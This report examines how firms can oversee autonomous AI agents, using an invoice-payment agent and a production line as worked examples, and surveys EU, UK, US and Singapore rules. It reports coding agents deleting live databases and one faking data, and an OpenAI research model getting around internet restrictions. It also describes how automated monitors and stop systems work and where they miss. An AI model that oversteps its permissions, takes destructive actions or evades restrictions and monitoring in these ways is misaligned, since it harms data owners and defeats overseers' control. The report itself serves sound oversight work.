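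Outside investigators depend on the company's cooperation. OpenAI chose which dates METR could investigate and had the right to remove non-public information, though METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR acknowledges knowing, while drafting and editing, that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in the future, but it stands by its findings.

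Incident databases also contain errors. The OECD's incident monitor uses AI to write its summaries. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes the data loss as permanent, although Lemkin had recovered the data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", which was also temporary. Adding up the losses in these records would therefore overstate the total.

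An agent's own explanation isn't reliable evidence either. Newspapers have quoted the apologies that agents wrote after deleting databases, but a language model can produce a plausible confession without any record of what caused its choice. Replit's agent was wrong even about whether Lemkin could restore his data.

The evidence comparing agents with people is especially weak. Amazon argues that a misconfigured role could have caused the same outage with any tool, or with an engineer typing commands by hand. This is a reasonable objection, because engineers deleted live databases long before agents existed. But firms don't publish how often their engineers do this, and a fair comparison would need error rates for agents and engineers doing the same tasks with the same permissions. It would also need to account for speed, since a person may pause long enough to notice that they are about to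 delete the wrong database.

### How often do agents cause harm?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often agents fail. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that researchers often don't agree even on how to measure this for single agents.

Surveys suggest that AI failures are common. In *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, Mills (2026) reports that three in four businesses told the standards body BSI they had experienced an AI failure in the past year. Fewer than half had a formal process for handling incidents, so many failures probably went unrecorded. But the figure covers all kinds of AI and doesn't measure how often each business's AI failed.

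Mills also cites an IBM finding that 92% of AI-related data breaches occurred at organisations without basic access controls. This fits the PocketOS and Binance cases, but it doesn't show how much these controls reduce the risk. If 92% of all organisations lacked them, those without controls would be no more likely to have a breach than the rest.

Anthropic's search is more useful because it includes the total number of runs. Four incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 35,000. The rate in ordinary office work could be much lower, since these incidents occurred in tests of the models, or higher if the search missed some cases. If one in 35,000 agent jobs led to a serious incident, a large company running 10,000 jobs a day would have one about every three and a half days.

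## What can replace constant human supervision?

No single measure can replace a person who checks every action, but a firm can combine several. It can limit what an agent can do, require human approval only for the few steps that matter most, check a sample of the rest, and keep a way to stop the agent. The evidence for these measures is uneven. Researchers have tested automated reviewers, for example, but hardly anyone has tested how to keep human overseers practised.

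Suppose the manufacturer's invoice agent prepares 10,000 payments a month, totalling about $1 million each working day. The firm no longer wants a clerk to check every payment.

### A register of agents

A firm first needs to know which agents it has. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and other experts at firms that were rapidly adopting agents. Nearly all wanted a register showing which agents exist, who owns each one, where it runs and whether it is still active. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells governance software and so benefits from demand for such registers.

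The invoice agent's entry might name the head of accounts as its owner, describe its purpose as preparing payments for goods the firm has ordered and received, and list the systems it can use. The entry should also have an expiry date, perhaps six months away. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that agents can keep carrying out an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on. The agent would lose its access on the expiry date unless the owner renewed it, so the owner would regularly have to consider whether the firm still needs the agent.

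A register doesn't help with agents that nobody has entered in it. Employees can now build agents without programming, and some companies have thousands. The payment system should therefore accept requests only from registered agents. An unregistered agent might still waste time or leak information, but it couldn't pay anyone. Renewal can also become a formality, especially if one manager owns 300 agents.

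### Permissions and preset limits

An agent often runs with all the access of the employee who created it. One practitioner told Elsayed and Jones that a colleague with no right to see patients' records could get them through an agent built by someone who had that right. If a finance director sets up the invoice agent under her own login, it can approve any payment that she can. The agent should have its own account, which can read invoices, orders and delivery records and create payment requests, but can't release money or change a supplier's bank details.

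Written instructions are a poor substitute for such limits, because users rarely list everything an agent mustn't touch. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up a folder. The agent deletes the rubbish, along with an old settings file that held the only copy of the passwords for a live system.

The payment system itself can enforce further limits. It can block payments to anyone who isn't on the list of approved suppliers, block a second payment for the same invoice number, and stop paying for the day once payments reach, say, $1.5 million. The $50,000 approval threshold should apply to each supplier's total for the week. Otherwise, the agent could settle a $75,000 bill in two payments of $37,500 without approval.

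Such rules work only on information that the software can read reliably. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) tested rule-based checks on agents doing simulated tasks. In 15 of the 22 runs with false alarms, the checks flagged a recipient whom the user had authorised in ordinary text but who wasn't on the list of approved recipients. In one of those runs, the checks also caught a real mistake, a transfer to a placeholder instead of an account number. A firm that approves new suppliers by email would get many false alarms unless someone also added the suppliers to the list.

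Limits tend to loosen over time. FINRA oversees US brokers, and its *Market Access Rule*, a summary of inspections, describes firms without adequate rules for changing a trading limit during the day or for ending a temporary increase. The manufacturer could make the same mistake if someone raised the daily cap to $5 million for a busy week in December and forgot to lower it.

A cap also limits a loss without preventing it. On an ordinary day, a fraud of $400,000 would fit under the $1.5 million cap.

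### Separation of duties

Accountants have long divided the work of making payments among several people, so that nobody can both invent a supplier and pay it. The equivalent rule for AI agents is that no agent may both start and approve a payment. An invoice agent prepares the payment, a separate program compares it with the order and delivery record, and neither can edit the supplier list. A thief who takes control of the invoice agent then can't use it to release money.

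Two agents with separate passwords may still make the same mistake. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents and found only four that clearly described an independent check. To count as independent, the checker had to be separate from the agent or use meaningfully different evidence. A second call to the same model did not automatically qualify.

The approving program should fetch the order and the bank details itself. If it reads only the invoice agent's summary, it will approve any payment that the summary wrongly describes as correct. Checking the original records will still fail if a fraudster has already persuaded a clerk to change the supplier's bank details. Someone can catch this by phoning the supplier on a number the firm already had.

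### Human approval for a few steps

Shi and DiFranzo recommend asking for approval just before a step that is hard to reverse. The request should show exactly what will change, which records it will affect, which rule allows it, and what remains uncertain.

For the invoice agent, these steps might be payments over $50,000, first payments to new suppliers, and payments to suppliers whose bank details have changed. If there are 110 of these a month, a clerk who checks each for ten minutes will need about 18 hours. Checking all 10,000 payments for one minute each would take 167 hours.

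Fewer requests for approval also leave time for better methods of review. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that approvers record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. A clerk with only five payments a day to approve has time to do this. The firm would also learn how often the clerk and the agent disagree.

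The owner should also approve any plan to change how the agent works, such as a new way of matching invoices to partial deliveries. A mistake in the plan could affect thousands of payments, and people seem to examine plans more carefully than single actions. The payment system must still enforce its limits in case the agent departs from the plan.

### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer can check every action without getting tired. How well it works depends heavily on what it judges, as three tests of the reviewer in Claude Code show.

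| What the reviewer had to catch | Number of actions | Share it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real cases in which an agent overstepped | 52 | 17% |
| Over-broad actions after deliberately ambiguous requests | 142 | 81% |

The 17% comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company tested the reviewer on cases from its own employees' sessions, and the reviewer missed about nine of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

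The 81% comes from an independent test by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests that had a clear purpose but were often vague about exactly what the agent could change. The reviewer let through 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond the user's authority, and it blocked about 20% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues point out that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose hard cases. An AI model graded the actions, and a person who also judged 50 of them agreed with it on 44.

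People find ambiguous cases hard too. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged whether each of 106 changes by simulated office agents was authorised, and 28 of the changes had no clear majority for yes or no. A firm can therefore help both human and automated reviewers by writing clearer rules. For example, "pay listed suppliers no more than the amount ordered" leaves much less to interpretation than "pay our usual suppliers promptly".

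A reviewer model from another developer should share fewer blind spots with the agent, though the two models may have learned from similar text. Both will make errors if the supplier records are wrong.

Developers also differ on what a reviewer should see. Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't influence the decision. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's research monitoring reads the reasoning a model produces before it acts. Anthropic considers the two approaches complementary. Reading the reasoning may reveal a bad intention behind a harmless-looking action, and checking the action may catch a model that hides its intention.

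OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. The company hasn't disclosed what share of its total model activity it monitors. The monitoring also takes up staff time. If the responsible teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

A firm can test a reviewer on past failures. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved, with new monitoring added. The monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be minor. The manufacturer could do the same with every fraudulent or duplicate invoice it has received, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model. The test would not show whether the reviewer could catch a new kind of fraud.

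### Records

The payment system, not the agent, should write the record of the agent's actions and store it where the agent's account can't change or delete anything.

A common way to detect changes to old log entries is to give each entry a short code, which the software computes from that entry and the previous entry's code. Anyone who alters an old entry must then recompute every later code. If the firm keeps a copy of the latest code elsewhere, the recomputed code won't match it. This method can't show whether the entries were true when the system wrote them.

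Of the 63 documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, 37 clearly described a record of what the agent did. Only six clearly described a point at which someone or something could step in before a consequential action, and one described how an affected person could challenge the result. A log may show that a payment went out but not who authorised it or which version of the firm's rules applied. The invoice agent's record should contain both, along with a reference number that a supplier can quote in a dispute.

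Detailed records also reduce privacy, because they can include employees' messages and suppliers' personal details. The firm has to decide who may read them and when to delete them.

### How many payments to check

The firm can use its records to check a random sample of payments. If a share *p* of payments is faulty, the chance that a single payment is sound is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* payments are all sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one fault is:

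1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose the firm wants to be 95% confident that fewer than one payment in 1,000 is faulty. If the fault rate were one in 1,000, the chance of finding no faults in a sample of *n* payments would be 0.999^*n*. This falls to 5% when *n* ≈ 2,995, so the firm needs to check about 3,000 payments and find no faults.

This assumes that the reviewer notices every fault. If reviewers notice only a share *d* of faults, the chance of finding one in any given payment falls from *p* to *p* × *d*. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The table shows how the required sample grows, assuming that each payment takes one minute to review and a reviewer costs $30 an hour.

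| Faults the reviewer notices | Clean samples needed | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 | 50 hours | $1,500 |
| 80% | 3,700 | 62 hours | $1,900 |
| 50% | 6,000 | 100 hours | $3,000 |
| 13.6% | 22,000 | 367 hours | $11,000 |

At the lowest rate, the firm would need more than two months of payments. If ten of a month's 10,000 payments were faulty, even a reviewer who read all 10,000 would have a 23% chance of finding none of the faults if they noticed only 13.6% of faults on average.

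The 13.6% figure comes from people approving commands in coding sessions, so it may be far off for accounts clerks. The firm can measure its own rate by planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. If it adds 50 false invoices and the clerk catches 40, her catch rate is about 80%. The payment system must block the planted invoices she misses.

The calculation also assumes that the firm picks payments at random, that faults are independent, that reviewers are equally likely to notice any fault, and that the fault rate stays constant. A new model or a change to the agent's instructions could alter that rate, so the firm should start a new sample after either change. The firm also needs a clear definition of a fault, since reviewers may disagree about whether a payment was authorised.

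Even if a sample of its payments contains no errors, the agent could have a fault rate just under one in 1,000 and make nearly ten bad payments a month, so a clean sample doesn't show that it is safe for large payments.

### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

In September 2026, an OpenAI research model found a way to reach an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI's monitoring detected this and a person acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as it was expected to. Staff were then unsure whether it should have stopped, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

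In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping such runs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every research job gets an identification number. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a person or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses permission. Stopping a job therefore doesn't depend on the job's own code obeying a command, which matters because researchers change that code frequently.

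A stop takes up to 35 seconds to work because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking permission for each request. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule already covered research on the most advanced models and would soon cover the rest. OpenAI also checks constantly for models running outside the system.

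CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that Control Room cuts off the model, but that other parts of a job may keep running. OpenAI hasn't published independent test results or disclosed how often it has used the system. Control Room is for OpenAI's own research, so a customer that uses an OpenAI model to pay invoices needs its own way to stop the agent.

The manufacturer could have its payment system check the agent's authorisation before each payment. If the agent makes 400 payments an hour, about four would go out in 35 seconds and 1,000 in two and a half hours. The stop must also cover payments already in the queue, which would otherwise go out after the agent stopped. Refusing all payments when the stop system fails is safe, but suppliers will complain if the refusals last a week.

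Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an untested power to stop is "a claim, not a fact". The firm could hold a drill every few months in which someone stops the agent without warning. Staff would time the stop, list the payments they would need to reverse, and check that the person on duty knew she was allowed to stop the agent. Written rules would help, such as stopping the agent after any two payments to the wrong account.

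Reversing a payment is harder than stopping one that hasn't been sent, because the recipient may refuse to return the money. Holding ordinary payments for a day before sending them would give the firm time to cancel them, but suppliers would be paid a day later.

A firm's controls also don't extend to other organisations' agents, even when its own agents deal with them, as Reid and colleagues point out. The manufacturer can't stop a supplier's agent from sending duplicate bills, but it can refuse to pay them.

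### What happened at Knight Capital

Share trading has relied on unsupervised software for much longer than accounts departments have. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule, published in the Federal Register as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), that requires brokers that send orders directly to an exchange to block any that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that brokers must also block orders with an unreasonable price or size and orders that look like duplicates. Brokers must control these checks themselves and review them every year, and the chief executive must certify that the checks comply with the rule.

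On 1 August 2012, with the rule in force, the broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of 45 minutes of faulty trading. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had missed one of Knight's eight servers when installing new trading code. That server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched the old function on, so customers' orders carrying that signal started it again.

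The function had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so the function now kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades and left Knight with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion.

Knight had a limit of $2 million on the account where these positions collected. But it hadn't connected the limit to the software that sent orders, so exceeding it didn't stop them. Knight relied on people watching a screen that showed trades only after they had happened, gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. If the limit had automatically blocked further orders, Knight's loss would probably have been small.

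Knight lacked several other checks. It did not require a second technician to review the installation. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but these were not set up as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. While the system was still trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those as well.

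The rule hadn't prevented any of this, because Knight had complied with it poorly. The SEC (2013) found that in its review, Knight had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, instead of asking what would happen if the trading software malfunctioned. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate that mentioned "processes" but didn't state that the controls complied with the rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, which was small compared with its trading loss.

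Nobody can count the accidents the rule has prevented, so one failure doesn't show that it is useless. But years later FINRA was still finding brokers that set unreasonable limits, didn't check some types of order or relied too heavily on vendors. A regulator or manager should therefore ask to see the software block an excessive order. For the invoice agent, a tester could request a payment that would exceed the daily cap and confirm that it doesn't go through.

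Knight's software contained no AI, and an engineer could have found the fault by testing the old function. Testing is less reliable for AI agents, so limits outside the agent are even more important for them.

### Staff who can take over

If the invoice agent stops, staff have to process the invoices by hand. At ten minutes each, 10,000 invoices take 1,667 hours, or a month's work for ten clerks. A firm that has kept only one clerk can process about a tenth of them in that month. It should decide beforehand which suppliers to pay first, and perhaps keep an older rule-based program for invoices that match their orders exactly.

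The remaining clerk also needs to stay in practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. The clerk might process 500 randomly chosen invoices a month by hand, which would take 83 hours. She would get to know new suppliers, and the firm could compare her decisions with the agent's.

They also recommend rotating people between tasks, enforcing breaks, and sharing long periods of oversight among several people. Training should cover the errors an agent typically makes and how people can tell when their attention is fading. If someone misses planted errors, the firm could give them a break, a different task or more training. Overseers shouldn't benefit from approving the agent's work or have targets for how much they approve.

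Mitchell and colleagues drew on research into automation, medicine and psychology for these proposals but haven't tested them on people who oversee AI agents. They acknowledge several drawbacks. Tracking how quickly a clerk approves payments is a form of workplace surveillance, and a manager could use the data to judge her performance. She might then wait 30 seconds before each click without reading any more carefully. People may also dislike systems that make them think harder.

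### Evidence and costs

| Measure | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Register with owners and expiry dates | Recommended by practitioners, effect untested | Time to keep entries current |
| Permissions and preset limits | Tests on simulated tasks, long use in share trading | False alarms and delayed payments |
| Separation of duties | Long use in accounting, little testing with agents | A second check on every payment |
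| Human approval for a few steps | Experiments show that attention falls as requests increase | 18 hours a month in the example |
| Automated reviewer | Several tests, with 11% to 81% of bad actions missed | About 20% extra computing at OpenAI |
| Audit samples | Sound mathematics, but reviewers' accuracy varies | At least 50 hours per sample |
| Central stop | In use at OpenAI, no independent results | All work halts if the stop system fails |
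| Regular work without AI | Recommended, untested for overseers of agents | 83 hours a month in the example |

With one audit sample a month, the approvals, audit and manual practice would take about 150 hours, almost as long as giving every payment a one-minute check. Those hours are more useful, because the clerk examines risky payments properly and keeps her skills. But the firm saves much less labour than it would by letting the agent run unchecked. It could save some of the time by auditing once a quarter after the agent has established a good record.

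If the firm grows to 100,000 payments a month, a sample of 3,000 is still enough to test for the same fault rate, while checking every payment would take ten times as long. The arrangement therefore suits large firms better than small ones. A firm with 300 invoices a month may do best to have a person approve them all.

### If the agent runs a production line

A production line needs the same measures, but the firm can't undo what a machine has done. For example, an agent might set the temperature and speed of a line that moulds 1,000 plastic parts an hour.

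When an agent controls machinery, its main permissions are physical limits. As with a robot, a separate controller should keep the temperature and speed within a safe range whatever the agent requests. One practitioner interviewed by Elsayed and Jones insisted that a person validate any change to machine settings. That would be impractical if the agent makes small adjustments every few seconds. An engineer could instead approve the range and let the agent adjust the settings within it.

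A firm should separate duties so that the agent that has to meet a production target doesn't also decide which parts pass inspection. Otherwise, the agent could meet the target by accepting worse parts.

Moulding can't be undone, so the firm has to hold finished parts until they pass inspection. If inspectors see them two hours after moulding, the line can produce 2,000 faulty parts before anyone notices. The firm would lose the material and the machine time, but no customer would receive a bad part.

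Random sampling also works less well, because faults on a production line often aren't independent. A damaged mould may spoil every part from then on. Checking one part every 15 minutes would limit the damage to about 250 parts. Checking four parts an hour at random could leave much longer gaps between checks.

The line would make about ten parts in the 35 seconds that OpenAI's system may take to stop a job. That delay would be acceptable for a quality problem but far too long if someone had caught a hand in the machine. An abrupt stop can also cause damage, for example if plastic hardens inside the equipment. So when the agent or its stop system fails, the separate controller should clear the material and shut the line down in a safe order.

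Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the cord on Toyota's production lines, which any worker may pull to stop production without being punished. A line with no workers has to rely on sensors, which detect only the problems that engineers have thought of, whereas a worker might also notice a strange smell.

Someone must also be close enough to deal with a stopped line and know how to run it without the agent. Operators could practise this at low speed during a planned shift each month. The firm should start while its experienced operators still work there, because they may be the only people who can teach the others.

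## What do laws require before harm occurs?

Few laws require a firm to put controls on an unsupervised agent before it starts work. The European Union (EU) has the most detailed rules, but they leave out many critical business functions, and the main rules don't apply until December 2027. Financial regulators already hold firms responsible for what their software does. New American proposals deal mostly with the companies that develop advanced models, so they would require little of a manufacturer that uses one.

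Two cases help to test how far the rules reach: the manufacturer's invoice agent, and a robot arm that uses a learned model to sort parts on a factory floor where people also work.

### What the EU's AI Act demands

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output, and stop it safely.

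The article requires oversight to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, but doesn't require a person to approve every action. A monitored queue with a stop button might be enough for one system but not for another. Only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has a fixed rule. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

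Article 26 requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell workers before using it in their workplace. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend its use and inform the developer and the authorities. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these are duties to take care rather than to achieve a result, but that the duty to suspend is absolute.

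An effective overseer needs information, understanding, power and time, and the two articles cover all of these except time. A firm could argue that it complies by giving a trained clerk a stop button, even if she has to oversee 400 decisions an hour. A regulator might reply that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" at that speed, but the Act sets no minimum time per decision and no maximum workload.

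Firms may also substitute paperwork for oversight. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that when firms have to show who oversees a system, they typically point to an organisational chart, which shows who has the job but not whether that person can do it.

### Why the invoice agent falls outside

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. It can also be high-risk because its intended use is on a list covering eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list as exhaustive, though the Commission can add to it.

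Paying suppliers isn't on the list. The closest listed use is assessing people's creditworthiness, but the guidelines exclude systems that assess only companies. The agent isn't a safety component either, because the European Commission excludes "purely financial loss" from the kinds of danger that would make it one. The Commission also gives billing controls as an example of a function unrelated to safety. The high-risk rules therefore don't cover an agent that could send $5 million to a fraudster, though they probably cover a simple program that ranks applicants for a warehouse job.

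This is because the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, not the finances of firms. That is sensible when only the firm's own money is at risk, because the owners bear the loss and have reason to prevent it. But the list also generally omits software maintenance, which can harm people outside the firm. When a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, the victims included rental firms and their customers, who had no say in how PocketOS used AI. Most AI falls into the Act's minimal-risk category, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

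An agent's risk category depends on what its developer intends it to be used for, not on how much freedom it has. Adding a human approver to a system that ranks job applicants therefore doesn't make it low-risk. The developer can claim an exemption if the system does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. Developers can't avoid the rules by dividing the job among several agents, because the guidelines treat linked agents that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system.

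Some agents would therefore be high-risk even in an ordinary small business. Mona, the agent that runs the Stockholm café, recruits baristas and manages their work. An agent with those duties would probably fall under the employment rules once they apply, even though most of its decisions are about food supplies.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an agent would count as high-risk if its developer markets it for all kinds of office work without clearly excluding high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. This reading could bring many popular agents under the high-risk rules, however a particular customer uses them. But even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

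A deployer can also acquire a developer's duties by changing a system's purpose. If the invoice agent's developer has clearly excluded hiring and the manufacturer still uses the agent to rank job applicants, the manufacturer takes on the developer's obligations, including those in Article 14.

### What already applies to the invoice agent

The manufacturer has some duties now. The AI Act requires it to support its staff in learning about AI, even when it uses ordinary systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers softened this duty in July 2026. Firms previously had to ensure that staff knew enough, but now they only have to take measures to help them learn. Since August 2026, people must also be told when they are dealing with an AI system, which could matter if the agent emails a supplier's staff.

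Data protection law applies to any system that handles personal data, and Reed and colleagues find that regulators haven't accepted an AI's autonomy as an excuse. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected that argument. But the invoice agent handles few personal details, and data protection law wouldn't stop it from paying a company twice.

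### When the high-risk rules start

The high-risk rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for products a year later. Shortly before the first date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
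| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards that show developers how to comply weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that European standards bodies had since published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The new dates don't depend on the standards being ready, so The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advised companies on 20 November not to expect another delay.

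A high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. Further units of the same system are exempt too, so a manufacturer could keep selling an unchanged product for years. AI agents will probably lose the exemption sooner, because developers often replace the underlying model within months. But it isn't yet clear whether replacing the model always counts as a significant change.

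### The robot on a shared floor

The robot comes under the Machinery Regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). The regulation applies to machines placed on the market from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation*, a page from BAuA, Germany's federal institute for workplace safety. A robot placed on the EU market in 2026 stays under the older directive.

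The regulation has special requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning that machine learning can change what they do. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and area of movement. It must also allow people to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

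The strictest procedure applies when the self-evolving software keeps people safe, for example by detecting a worker and stopping the arm. According to Nemko Digital, a certification company, the manufacturer then can't certify the machine, so an independent body has to assess it. The term "self-evolving" is somewhat ambiguous, because a model that learned from examples before delivery may not change afterwards. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* takes it to cover AI-based safety systems generally.

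These rules give manufacturers a good reason to keep safety functions separate from the AI, which is also the safer design. For example, a learned model might only choose which part a robot arm picks up, while a laser scanner and a conventional controller slow the arm when someone approaches. Because the model then performs no safety function, the manufacturer can probably avoid the strictest procedure.

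Under the July 2026 amendments, the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machines. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, explains that a manufacturer should therefore not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. For about 18 months from January 2027, however, new robots will have to meet the rules on self-evolving behaviour but not the additional requirements on AI.

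The factory that uses the robot may have fewer AI-specific duties than a firm that uses AI for hiring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission must carry over. They include human oversight by design, record-keeping and incident reporting, which are mainly the developer's responsibility. The list omits Article 26 of the AI Act, so no AI-specific rule will require the factory to assign a trained overseer to the robot unless the Commission goes further. General workplace-safety law still applies.

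According to Mondaq's *When AI Gets A Body*, a firm that retrains a robot's model or changes its purpose may legally become its manufacturer. A factory that teaches a robot arm to handle knives instead of sponges might therefore have to repeat the safety assessment.

### Named managers in finance

Financial regulation applies to deployers more directly than the AI Act does. In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires firms to achieve certain outcomes, such as treating customers fairly, whatever technology they use. Each senior manager also has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in an area covered by that statement, the FCA can penalise the manager if they didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

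If a bank ran the invoice agent, the manager in charge of payments would have to show that she had set sensible limits, tested them and acted on warnings, though she couldn't answer for every transfer. This makes it less unfair to hold her responsible for an agent she can't control, and gives her a personal reason to ask for that control before the agent starts work. The manufacturer's finance director has no equivalent duty to the FCA, even if her agent pays out more money.

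Reed and colleagues doubt that the approach will keep working. It relies on managers being able to foresee and control what might go wrong, which is harder with agents than with conventional software. They also describe a perverse incentive. A firm that monitors its agent closely collects evidence of problems it must then fix, whereas a firm that hardly monitors its agent can plausibly claim it didn't know about them. A regulator could reduce this incentive by treating poor monitoring as a breach in itself.

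The Mills Review, a 2026 report for the FCA on AI's long-term effects on retail finance, warns that the regulator may be unable to identify who is responsible for what an AI does, as quoted by Reed and colleagues. It leaves the solution to future reform. The review also proposes that the FCA use AI in its own supervision. Human supervisors rely on samples and reports, whereas software could examine millions of transactions, but the software might miss the same problems as the firms' own agents.

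Agents built on similar models could also endanger the financial system, even if each bank supervised its own agent well. Reed and colleagues note that such agents may adopt the same strategy without agreement between firms, and so move markets suddenly. The House of Commons Treasury Committee has recommended AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026. Reed and colleagues also expected Britain to designate major AI providers as "critical third parties" by then, which would bring them partly under financial regulation.

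Since 2011, American banking regulators have advised banks to test a model before using it, have independent staff challenge it, and keep monitoring it. The regulators revised this guidance on model risk in April 2026 but excluded generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore covers a bank's conventional credit-scoring model but not an AI agent that handles its invoices. Banks still have a general duty to manage their risks. The market access rule for brokers remains a rare example of a law that requires automatic limits on unsupervised software.

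### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which IMDA published in January 2026, fits the invoice agent better than any of these laws does. It advises firms to assess and limit an agent's risks beforehand, make people accountable for it, build in technical controls, and inform its users. It also recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular checks that human oversight still works.

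The framework is voluntary, so a firm can ignore it without penalty, though a large customer or an insurer could give it some force by making compliance a condition of doing business. Its main advantage is speed. IMDA could publish advice on agents while the EU was still postponing rules it had drafted before agents were common.

### American proposals for developers

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, as Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?*) Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls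 are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors will check.

Members of Congress have also made three major proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

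| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
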